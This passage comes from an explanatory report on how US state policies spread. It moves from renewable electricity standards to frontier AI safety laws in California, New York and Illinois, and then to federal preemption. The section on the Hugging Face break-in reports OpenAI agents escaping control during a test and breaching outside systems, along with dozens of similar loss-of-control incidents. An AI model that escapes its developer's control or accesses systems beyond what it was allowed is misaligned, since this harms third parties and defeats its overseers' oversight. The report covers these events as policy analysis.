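Many conditions helped predict whether a state acted, including a liberal public, higher incomes, population growth and Democratic control of the legislature. Far fewer predicted how much the law required, and only Democratic control did so in both versions of the second stage. Each additional chamber under Democratic control raised the required increase by 0.2 to 0.28 percentage points a year. At the higher figure, an 11-year schedule would end with a requirement about 3 points higher if Democrats controlled both chambers instead of one.

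An earlier study by Carley and Miller found that the public's ideology and a state's wealth predicted stringency, but the Democratic share of seats did not. Berry, Laird and Stefes attribute the difference to Carley and Miller's use of the percentage of seats in the lower house, since a bill has to pass both houses. A party with 51 percent of the seats in each house can pass a law that it could not pass with 60 percent in one and 49 percent in the other.

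The governor's party had no clear effect on whether a state acted. Governors can still block particular bills, as the governors of California and Nevada did with vetoes.

The results give limited support to policy feedback. The amount of renewable power a state already had did not predict a more ambitious law, and it made a state more likely to act only where one party held more than 60 percent of legislative seats. But existing output is a rough measure of the renewable industry's political strength, since a few active developers may lobby harder than the owners of many old plants.

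Berry, Laird and Stefes did not include other states' targets among the explanations they tested, so their results can't rule out competition. In the version covering more years, laws also became more ambitious over time, even after controlling for the other conditions. Cheaper wind turbines could explain that trend, as could states trying to outdo the laws passed the year before.

Parinandi (2020) points out in *Policy Inventing and Borrowing among State Legislatures* that researchers have mostly studied how states borrow policies and paid little attention to how they invent them. He divided renewable standards into hundreds of provisions and examined when legislatures wrote their own instead of borrowing from another state.

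Competition makes it hard to separate borrowed provisions from original ones. If a neighbour requires 20 percent, a legislature that copies the figure has borrowed it, but one that chooses 25 percent to get ahead is also responding to the neighbour, even though its figure may be new. An original provision therefore doesn't prove that legislators ignored other states. Borrowing also doesn't necessarily make standards stricter. Parinandi, Hoose and Sohn (2024) have since studied how states adopt provisions that favour carbon-emitting sources within their renewable policies.

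### Competing for plants or for first place

Interviews can reveal motives that adoption dates do not. Smithwood interviewed 45 legislators, regulators, environmentalists and others in the six New England states. He didn't tell them in advance that he was interested in other states, and he asked about other states only at the end. By then, about two-thirds of those who gave full interviews had brought them up.

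Some people in Connecticut and Maine described other states' targets as a reason to raise their own. Connecticut's increase looks like imitation. An environmental activist there recalled a consensus in 2005 "to bump it up like other states from ten to twenty percent". Maine's was closer to competition for business. A Maine senator said the state added a requirement for new plants partly so that it could supply its neighbours' growing demand.

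Vermont did the opposite and declined to adopt a binding standard at the time. Four of the seven people who gave full interviews there named the chance to sell certificates to other states as a main reason. If a Vermont wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and sells the certificates to Massachusetts suppliers for $40 each, customers in Massachusetts pay $4 million a year toward the plant. If Vermont makes its own utilities retire the certificates, Vermont's customers pay instead.

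Competition for the same power plants could encourage a stricter standard in Maine and discourage any standard in Vermont. A model that estimates one average effect for all neighbours might combine these opposite effects and show no effect. Smithwood concluded that competition was real but only partly explained how standards spread.

The interviews also suggest that competition over jobs may show up more in the rules on eligible sources than in the percentage required. A higher percentage may not bring plants to a state if suppliers can buy certificates from elsewhere, but eligibility rules can favour local firms directly. A senior Maine legislator said the state's 100-megawatt size limit was partly meant to protect small hydropower producers from cheap electricity from Quebec. A New Hampshire official said the state's limit on biomass plants suited local plants, which were smaller than those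 elsewhere. California's dispute over a 33 percent requirement was also about where the plants would be.

Lyon and Yin found that states with high unemployment were less likely to adopt a standard, the opposite of what we would expect if the need for jobs drove adoption. Berry, Laird and Stefes suggest that states in economic trouble avoided a policy that might raise electricity prices. Even so, states may well have hoped that a standard would bring jobs.

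A state competing to lead the country would have to watch the leading state, however far away it was, and a high target with a distant deadline might be enough to take first place. Chandler found no influence from outside a state's region. Smithwood's interviewees seldom mentioned distant states other than California and New Jersey, which was known for its solar programme. So there is little sign of a national contest for first place, at least until about 2010.

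That may have changed with the 100 percent laws, when supporters in Hawaii and Nevada openly talked about their states' rank. The statistical studies can't show whether it did because their data end too early. The amendment study stops in 2009, six years before Hawaii's law, and the 2018 study stops in 2013. Hoffer's data end in 2014, so they include Ohio's freeze but not the repeals in West Virginia, Kansas, Montana and Texas.

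The influence of other states would also be difficult to test for in the 100 percent laws passed since 2019, because half of them came in the first year after Democrats gained full control. That fits the finding that Democratic legislatures set more ambitious targets. Oregon and Rhode Island are better places to look. Democrats had controlled both since 2013, but Oregon didn't pass its law until 2021 and Rhode Island until 2022. Party control can't explain that timing, but cheaper solar power, national campaigns and other states' laws all could.

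## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

Three states enacted frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026. California went first, with a law much milder than a bill its governor had vetoed the year before. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, but the governor signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. Illinois went further than both by requiring annual independent audits. California officials have since proposed mandatory safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

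*Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers the same three states. Many other states regulate particular uses of AI. New Jersey's 2025 law on deceptive deepfakes, for example, punishes people who make or share them. It isn't a frontier AI law because it doesn't require developers to manage the risks of their most capable models.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

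Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

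OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should write such rules. Anthropic objected to early drafts. After legislators made some of the changes it wanted, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A small model that helps run a power grid could do more damage than a large one that drafts emails. The bill's defenders could answer that dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, before anyone knows how people will use them.

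### A milder law in 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a narrow bill that mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had added disclosure duties for the largest companies, based on the experts' advice.

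The experts called their approach "trust but verify". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 tries to ease this problem by making companies disclose what they know about the risks, so that lawmakers have more evidence when they write later laws.

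Under SB 53, a large developer has to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The framework describes how the company handles catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The company decides most of what it commits to in the framework. If it commits to little, it has little to comply with, although the weak framework is still public.

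The July version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in September, before the bill reached Newsom. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions had been dropped.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had joined similar federal or European agreements. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

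The two bills set very different penalties. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that spent $500 million on computing could have been fined $50 million. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million per violation, however much the model cost.

### New York moves toward California

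New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban similar to one in SB 1047. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

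Technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. A political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against one of the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

Governors of New York often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to change it the following year. Kathy Hochul bargained over the RAISE Act this way. She proposed replacing much of the text with language from California's law, and the sponsors kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. She signed the bill in December 2025, and the promised amendments became law in March 2026.

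The amended act no longer bars developers from releasing risky models. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold California uses. The act limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments cut the maximum fine for repeat violations by 90 percent before the law took effect.

New York's final law is stricter than California's in some ways. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents sooner.

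Hochul presented the match with California as an advantage because the two states would share one benchmark. A company that sells the same model in both states would rather write one framework than two. A governor who adopts the existing rules can also say she is adding little to the company's costs. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act when she signed it.

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

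In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires major frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement, and the state had cut one from SB 53.

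An audit addresses the main weakness of a framework that a company writes for itself, which is that the public may not find out whether the company follows it. For example, a developer might promise to test each model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks. Under a disclosure law, the public can read that promise, but an auditor with access to the company's records can check whether it ran the tests.

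Pritzker said the states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to. In the statement StateScoop quotes, he did not cite New York's or California's law as the reason. The July break-in at Hugging Face probably had little effect on the contents of the Illinois law, because the legislature normally finishes its regular session by the end of May.

### The three laws compared

The table gives the main duties under each law, using New York's act as amended.

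| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California | Large developers of frontier models |
| Safety framework | Published by the company | Published by the company | Required |
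| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

The duties in California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed was due to take effect after 90 days, but amendments moved the date to January 1, 2027, so published dates differ. California's law also protects employees who report serious safety risks. The RAISE Act has no such section, although New York's general labour law protects some whistleblowers.

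Suppose a company determines on March 1, 2027 that a reportable incident has occurred and nobody is in immediate danger. It has until March 4 to tell New York and until March 16 to tell California. If both laws cover the incident, the company has to plan for the New York deadline.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. The laws probably put more pressure on companies by making them publish their safety plans, since a developer that breaks a public promise risks its reputation as well as a fine.

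### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said experimental versions of OpenAI's models had escaped the company's control and breached other systems too, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

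OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. In November, Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests properly.

The break-in exposed a gap in SB 53. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but an attack on another company's computers may injure nobody. The attack could still qualify under another part of the definition, for example if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe, but the developer could argue that it did not have to report the attack.

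In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes how growing public alarm led Newsom to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

### California's next steps

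Newsom and California's legislature have since taken several steps, but only two of them are laws.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status in early December | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | SB 813 | Law | Criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems |
| September 9 | AB 1405 | Law | A state registry of AI auditors |
| September 18 | Executive order | In effect | Asks state agencies to recommend stricter rules |
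| November 18 | *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Mandatory standards, outside testing and emergency shutdowns |
| December 7 | Assure Act | Bill | Auditors inside AI companies and a power to halt training |
| December 7 | Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Bill | Limits on the use of AI to build better AI |

#### Two laws for auditors

Under SB 813, developers may choose to have an approved organisation assess their models. AB 1405 requires the state to open its auditor registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits required by state law. The laws regulate auditors and help companies find credible ones, but they do not require frontier developers to commission an audit.

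Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bills. It argued that California would set its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies facing different rules in each place.

SB 1047 would have exposed OpenAI to large fines and limited which models it could release, while the 2026 bills placed most of their new duties on auditors. OpenAI's support for the 2026 bills therefore does not necessarily mean it had become more willing to accept strict state laws since 2024.

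Newsom linked the two laws to "recent incidents" when he signed them, but both bills predated the break-in. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 1405*, 2025). By June 2026, she was already working with Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813 (Webster, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, 2026). The incidents may have helped the bills pass or encouraged Newsom to sign them, but they can't explain why legislators proposed them.

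#### From an order to recommendations

The executive order of September 18 responded to the incidents more directly. Newsom asked two state agencies how California could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also wanted companies to report more kinds of loss of control, including hacking by AI agents. The agencies had until November 16 to answer.

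Governor Newsom's order told agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405. It did not itself require any company to install a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom asked agencies for advice, whereas Governor Schwarzenegger's 2008 order raising the state's renewable target directed agencies to pursue a specific figure.

Their report, published on November 18, recommends that the state, instead of each company, set baseline safety standards, and that independent evaluators test models during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would reverse the basic arrangement of SB 53, under which a developer can comply just by keeping promises it wrote itself.

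The shutdown power would be a last resort. Companies would first need their own independently verified plans for containing a dangerous model. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act, as Johnson (2026) explained in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such an order may work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would be much harder to enforce after someone had copied the model elsewhere.

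The report also recommends giving the state power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. It says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately", although one expert who praised the report described this part as a ban. The AI Special Session campaign quotes the report's sentence with disapproval in *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*. The campaign wants a limit to start now because it fears that the state would recognise the danger too late to act.

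Newsom released the recommendations in Washington, and Johnson noted that observers widely expect him to run for president. Newsom contrasted California with President Trump, saying Trump had left regulation to the companies. Presidential ambition would give Newsom a reason to be seen leading on AI, but he probably had the same ambition when he vetoed SB 1047. The incidents and the public's reaction to them better explain why he changed his position in 2026.

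Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly and said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His support makes a law more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since neither the recommendations nor his pledge commits the legislature to any particular text.

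#### The December bills

California legislators introduced several bills on December 7, the first day of the new session. One of them, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let officials stop a company from training a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which is based on a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

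Auditors who work permanently inside a company could see problems that a yearly audit would miss. If a model escaped from a test in February and the next audit was in November, an outside auditor might not learn about the escape for nine months, or at all if the company kept poor records. An auditor inside the company could report it that week. But auditors who spend years with the same company may grow too close to its staff to challenge them.

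Senator Josh Becker's office calls his Keeping Human Control of AI Act "AI pacing" legislation (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). Focal News reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can spend on recursive self-improvement. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models.

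The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Becker said the bill would apply to the five developers moving fastest but did not name them, and he has not settled what the evaluations would cost.

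A limit set as a share of a company's total computing power rises as that total grows. With a limit of 20 percent, a developer with 1 million chips could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement. If it doubled its stock to 2 million, it could use 400,000. A percentage renewable target also grows with electricity sales, which makes the rule more demanding. Growth under the computing limit instead lets companies do more of what the state wants to restrict. Officials could lower the percentage at the quarterly reviews.

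According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), a package introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would go further than a limit, which allows some of the work to continue. Bonta sponsors Becker's bill with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. With the attorney general and the incoming governor asking for stricter rules, the bills start with more support from senior officials than SB 1047 had.

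### Which way the laws have moved

Frontier AI laws have not become steadily stricter, since lawmakers have both loosened and tightened the requirement for an outside audit. California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit from 2026, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have delayed it until 2030. The final SB 53 had no audit requirement, but Illinois enacted a yearly one in 2026. California's November recommendations and the Assure Act would go further than Illinois by involving auditors while a company is still developing a model.

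A ratchet, however, requires a state to tighten a law it already has, and none of the three states has yet made developers' duties stricter after enacting them. Only New York has rewritten its law, and the changes weakened it. California has added rules for auditors and is considering stricter bills. If the legislature rejects those bills, as it rejected or delayed several increases in the renewable target, SB 53 will remain much as Newsom signed it.

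Competition between states explains little about how these laws developed. Hochul gave up stricter terms that New York's legislature had already passed, which she would have had no reason to do if the state had been trying to outdo California. She seems to have been imitating California instead, which fits her stated wish for a shared benchmark. Illinois did go further than California, but its legislators could have wanted audits regardless of what other states required.

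The bill histories suggest that California's renewed interest in audits was not a response to Illinois, although Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 two months after Pritzker signed the Illinois law. Wiener had proposed audits in 2024, and Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill 17 months before Illinois enacted its law.

Politicians do talk about how their state ranks. Newsom's office called the auditor laws "first-in-the-nation" and calls the state's framework "nation-leading", and Pritzker's office also called the Illinois law "nation-leading". Supporters of renewable targets in Hawaii and Nevada used similar language. Such language shows that governors think voters like to hear that their state is ahead. Hochul, however, gave up a chance to claim the strictest law in the country.

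The break-in is a more likely cause of California's proposals. Newsom's order asked specifically about reporting the kind of hacking that had just taken place, and he returned to the idea of emergency shutdown two years after vetoing a bill that included it. But the break-in's effect is hard to separate from that of the Anthropic researcher's warning and Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came shortly before the order. A widely reported event could also lead several states to act at once without any of them influencing the others.

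AEI argues that disclosure is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53's designers expected lawmakers to draw on companies' disclosures when writing later laws. California's proposals could therefore be the intended next stage, although the most influential evidence came from a break-in that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report.

Three laws in ten months, all from states under full Democratic control, are too few to separate these explanations statistically. New York may offer the next useful comparison. Hochul accepted California's law as a benchmark when it was the mildest version available. If California enacts mandatory standards and New York adopts the same ones, that would be evidence of imitation, particularly if legislators cite California's text. If New York tried to exceed them, competitive ratcheting would become more plausible.

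## Federal limits on what states may require

Congress can preempt state law, meaning override it with federal law, to stop states from tightening a rule. It never preempted state renewable standards. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed several ways to preempt state AI laws, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### Why states had room on electricity

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which a generator sells power to a company that resells it. States regulate retail sales and decide what kinds of power plants to allow or encourage. An RPS governs what retail suppliers must buy, so it falls mostly under state authority. In 2012 FERC decided it had no authority over certificates sold separately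 from power.

Federal law also limits how states may pay for power plants. Maryland promised a new gas plant a fixed price on condition that it sold into the regional wholesale auction. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) because Maryland had replaced the auction price with its own. The Court left states free to support clean power in ways that do not depend on selling into the auction.

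The Senate approved versions of a national renewable electricity standard in 2002 and 2005, and the House did so in 2007 and 2009, but the two chambers never agreed on one. The 2009 version was part of the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which passed the House 219 to 212. The standard would have required large electricity suppliers to reach 20 percent by 2020, with about a quarter of that coming from energy efficiency.

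The 2009 bill would have let states go further than the federal government on renewable power, but it would have barred them from running their own cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 while a federal programme got started. The Senate never voted on the bill.

### Two court challenges

With no federal standard to rely on, opponents turned to the Constitution, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

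In *Energy and Environment Legal Institute v. Epel* (2015), an advocacy group whose members included a coal company challenged Colorado's renewable electricity mandate. Colorado shares a grid with other states, so the mandate reduced sales for coal producers elsewhere. The group argued that Colorado was therefore regulating business outside its borders.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Supreme Court had used this argument to strike down laws that tied prices in one state to prices in another. Colorado had not set prices, and its rule hurt coal producers inside the state as much as those outside. He added that the group's theory would threaten ordinary health and safety rules, because many of those rules make manufacturers in other states change their products.

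The group made only this argument on appeal, so the court did not decide whether a state may favour its own plants. Colorado had removed its extra credit for in-state power in 2013, while the case was pending.

The Second Circuit came closer to that question in *Allco Finance v. Klee* (2017). Allco, a solar developer, owned a plant in Georgia whose certificates did not count in Connecticut, which accepted them only from plants in New England or from plants in neighbouring grid regions that delivered their power into New England. Allco argued that this rule was discriminatory. It also argued that Connecticut had intruded on FERC's authority by soliciting bids for renewable power and directing utilities toward contracts with the winners.

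Allco lost on both points. The court held that Connecticut could treat certificates from its own region as a different product because the state had a legitimate interest in building the supply that served its residents. It rejected the challenge to the contracts because utilities could decide whether to sign, FERC could review the terms, and payment, unlike in Maryland, did not depend on selling into an auction.

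Connecticut restricted eligible power to a region rather than to the state itself. A rule like Ohio's original one, which reserved half the requirement for in-state plants, would be harder to defend. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote in 2013 that Michigan could not constitutionally discriminate against renewable power from other states, though the case before him was decided on a different issue. The courts therefore left states free to raise the percentage of renewable power they require, but not necessarily to keep the resulting jobs in-state.

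### The 2025 order on state energy laws

On April 8, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Protecting American Energy From State Overreach*. It directed the attorney general to identify state energy and climate laws that might be unconstitutional or preempted, and to act against them. An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, so the order's effect depended on lawsuits.

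Within about three weeks, the Justice Department had sued four states. It tried to stop Hawaii and Michigan from suing oil companies over climate change, and it challenged laws in New York and Vermont that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. None of the suits challenged a renewable standard. The states' own legislators and regulators made the recent cutbacks to those standards.

### From a moratorium to a litigation task force

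The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws was much broader than anything Congress had considered for renewable power. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation into a budget bill, then offered to shorten it to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have blocked rules on both how people use AI and how companies build it, without adding federal safety rules in return.

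Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier AI laws after Trump signed the order.

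One of the task force's main arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The electricity cases make that argument harder to win. Gorsuch, by then on the Supreme Court, wrote its 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork from pigs raised in other states. The Court refused to treat a law as nearly always invalid just because it affects business in other states.

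The frontier AI laws also contain no preference for local companies. A challenger could still argue that a law's burden on national commerce clearly outweighs its benefits, and that argument would get stronger if states began to impose incompatible requirements.

Companies can also bring constitutional claims. A federal district court refused xAI's request to block a separate California law on disclosing training data, and by July 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

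### Two House bills in seven weeks

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

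| | Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State laws barred | Those that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents |
| Duration of the bar | Three years | No end date |
| What states keep | General laws, and rules on AI products after release | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, and the state's own purchases |
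| State attorneys general | May enforce the federal rules | May enforce the federal rules |

Press and legal accounts disagreed about whether the June draft would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could. The sponsors' wording may have caused some of the confusion. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists the three laws among those the draft would "federalize", separately from those it would preempt. But copying a state's rules into federal law does not keep the state's version in force, and the draft made no exception for these three laws.

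There is less doubt about the intention of the July bill. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the same three laws as examples of what the clause targets. The bill, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers in the covered areas. A state could argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not "new", although that reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose.

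The narrower wording matters a great deal for the bills California legislators introduced in December. The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly block a requirement to place outside auditors inside AI companies. It does not clearly block a limit on the computing power companies use for self-improvement, because such a limit is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But California would have no good way to check compliance with the limit, because the monthly reports and independent verification in the same state bill fall within the areas the Act would bar. The June draft would probably have blocked the limit too, because it covered training and other work done before a model's release.

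OpenAI also published a blueprint in June for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

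### Floor, ceiling and freeze

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. A ceiling makes the federal rule the most a state may require. A freeze stops states from acting for a fixed time. The table is based on the assumption that Congress enacts one of these in 2027.

| | Existing state laws | A stricter state law passed in 2028 | Who can tighten the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stay in force | Allowed | Congress, federal regulators and any state |
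| Ceiling | Lose effect in the areas it covers | Barred in those areas | Congress and federal regulators |
| Three-year freeze like the June draft's | Unenforceable until 2030 | Barred until 2030 | Congress and federal regulators, then states again from 2030 |

The renewable record gives some idea of what a federal ceiling or a temporary freeze would have done. If Congress had capped state mandates at 20 percent in 2009, California could not have enacted its 33 percent mandate in 2011, nor Hawaii its 100 percent mandate in 2015. A three-year freeze beginning in 2005 would have delayed the early increases in Texas, California and Colorado by one to three years, but would not have affected later increases.

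A federal floor would have mattered most in states that loosened their laws. Ohio could still have cut its own target to 8.5 percent in 2019, but its large suppliers would have had to meet the federal 20 percent requirement. A floor therefore makes a ratchet more likely, because it lets states tighten their laws but limits how far they can loosen them.

Even with a federal floor, however, a stricter state law may not increase the total amount of renewable electricity. Suppose two states each use 100 million megawatt-hours a year and the federal minimum is 20 percent, so together they need 40 million certificates. One state then raises its requirement to 33 percent. If its suppliers can sell their 13 million extra certificates to the other state for federal compliance, the second state needs only 7 million more, and the total is still 40 million. The total rises to 53 million only if the first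 state's suppliers must retire all 33 million of their certificates.

Unlike renewable electricity mandates, AI safety duties have no tradable certificates. If one state requires a developer to test a model more thoroughly before release, and the developer sells the same model everywhere, users in every state may benefit. A stricter state AI law can therefore have more effect nationally than a stricter renewable target. Opponents of state AI laws object that this lets one legislature set terms for the whole country.

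A freeze matters more when its subject changes quickly. Renewable targets rose over two decades, so a three-year freeze would have been a modest delay, but all three frontier AI laws came within ten months.

A freeze can also be extended past its deadline, as an Ohio committee wanted to do with that state's freeze on its renewable target. The June draft's bar would have expired unless Congress renewed it, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, and Trahan's office presented the deadline as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. If the bar had expired, states could generally have enforced their old statutes again without passing new ones.

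States can also defer to federal rules voluntarily. California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule, if the federal rule is at least equivalent. This removes some duplication, and the legislature can still require more later.

### The case for one national rule

The FRONTIER Act's two sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". Obernolte's office adds that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). State rules differ little so far, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. The differences could grow quickly if California adopts mandatory standards and other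 states write different ones.

Another argument is that a federal agency could oversee auditors more competently than states can. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that under the Illinois law, AI companies pay their own auditors and no state agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. Auditors might then compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules for their independence and remove those who do poor work. The FRONTIER Act would do this for the auditors who assess the largest developers.

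Bullock also notes that xAI has published only a bare safety framework under California's law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year.

For a developer in California, the federal bill would be stricter than state law in several ways. It would require a yearly compliance audit, which SB 53 does not, and would count each day of a violation separately. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A federal ceiling can therefore increase companies' obligations when it takes effect, even though it stops states from increasing them further.

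The June draft was less strict than some state laws on incident reporting. It gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The case against a ceiling

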